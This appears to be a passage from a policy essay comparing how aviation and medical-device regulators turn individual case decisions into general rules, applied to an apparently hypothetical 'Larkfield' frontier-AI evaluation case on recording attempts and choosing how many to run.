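When an aircraft has a new feature that the existing rules don't cover, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes "special conditions" for that design. It publishes them with its reasons, and later manufacturers with the same feature usually get much the same conditions. After several such cases, the agency often stops asking for comments in advance, because the public has already had a chance to comment on the same text.

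In the late 1980s, the FAA began issuing special conditions to protect electronic flight controls from strong radio and radar signals. Aircraft came to depend so heavily on electronics that new designs routinely needed these conditions, and the agency made them a general rule in 2007. Manufacturers had been designing to similar requirements for years by then, so the rule probably changed little for most of them, but the delay had meant about two decades of repeated paperwork.

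Waiting to make a general rule can also prevent a mistake from spreading. In 2007 the FAA issued special conditions for the lithium-ion batteries in Boeing's 787. Boeing had calculated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013, two batteries gave off smoke within two weeks, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. The FAA grounded the American planes. If it had immediately made the 2007 conditions a general rule, other manufacturers might have relied on the same assumptions.

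#### New kinds of medical device

The FDA turns cases into rules much sooner. A company whose device has no predecessor can use a route called De Novo. If the FDA agrees that the device is safe and effective enough, its decision also creates a new category in the regulations, with conditions that later devices must meet. Congress designed the procedure so that a single decision can do this without notice and comment.

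In April 2018, for example, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, an AI system that looks for eye disease in people with diabetes, after examining a trial of 900 patients in ordinary clinics. The new category created by this decision requires makers of similar software to supply clinical evidence, test whether people can use the product properly, and describe which later changes could affect its safety. A competitor, EyeArt, used the quicker 510(k) route in 2020, with IDx-DR as its predicate.

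The first company bears most of the cost of settling what evidence the FDA wants. By law, it also pays a fee almost seven times that of a company using 510(k). Competitors still have to run their own trials, but they know what a successful application looks like. A frontier developer whose case sets a norm would be in a position similar to the first company's, so developers would have some reason to wait for a rival to go first.

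The FDA can write a rule after one case partly because the rule mostly specifies what a company must prove and leaves the software's design to developers. The nuclear and aviation criteria were often more technical, so regulators had good reason to see more designs before settling on the criteria.

### Which parts of the Larkfield advice to convert

A regulator can turn a case into a rule one part at a time. In Larkfield's case, it could start with a rule requiring every developer to keep detailed records of its attempts and scores. This would make sense for almost any model, and the regulator could check it easily. The published cases would also work better, because the regulator could see from the records which developers had followed them.

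The advice to keep adding attempts until the score stops rising should remain guidance for longer, because it will stop working for some models. The regulator should make it a rule only after several reviews of different developers' models have reached the same conclusion for the same reasons, and after its evaluators have looked for models on which the method fails. It should also wait if evaluators are still learning something from every new review.

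A fixed number, such as fifty attempts, would suit only companies well behind the frontier, where evaluators have already tested many models with similar abilities. Even then, a developer should be able to show that another number works.

Publishing a case is less effective when the safeguard is expensive. If a safeguard delays a release by three months, few developers will adopt it because they read about somebody else's case. The 60% in the invented example might fall close to zero, and publication would save almost nothing. A rule that applies to everyone from the same day removes the fear of falling behind, which could justify writing one for only five firms even if the staff-days saved would not. Those firms would probably fight it for years. In the meantime, the regulator could publish the case and ask all five to adopt the safeguard from the same date.
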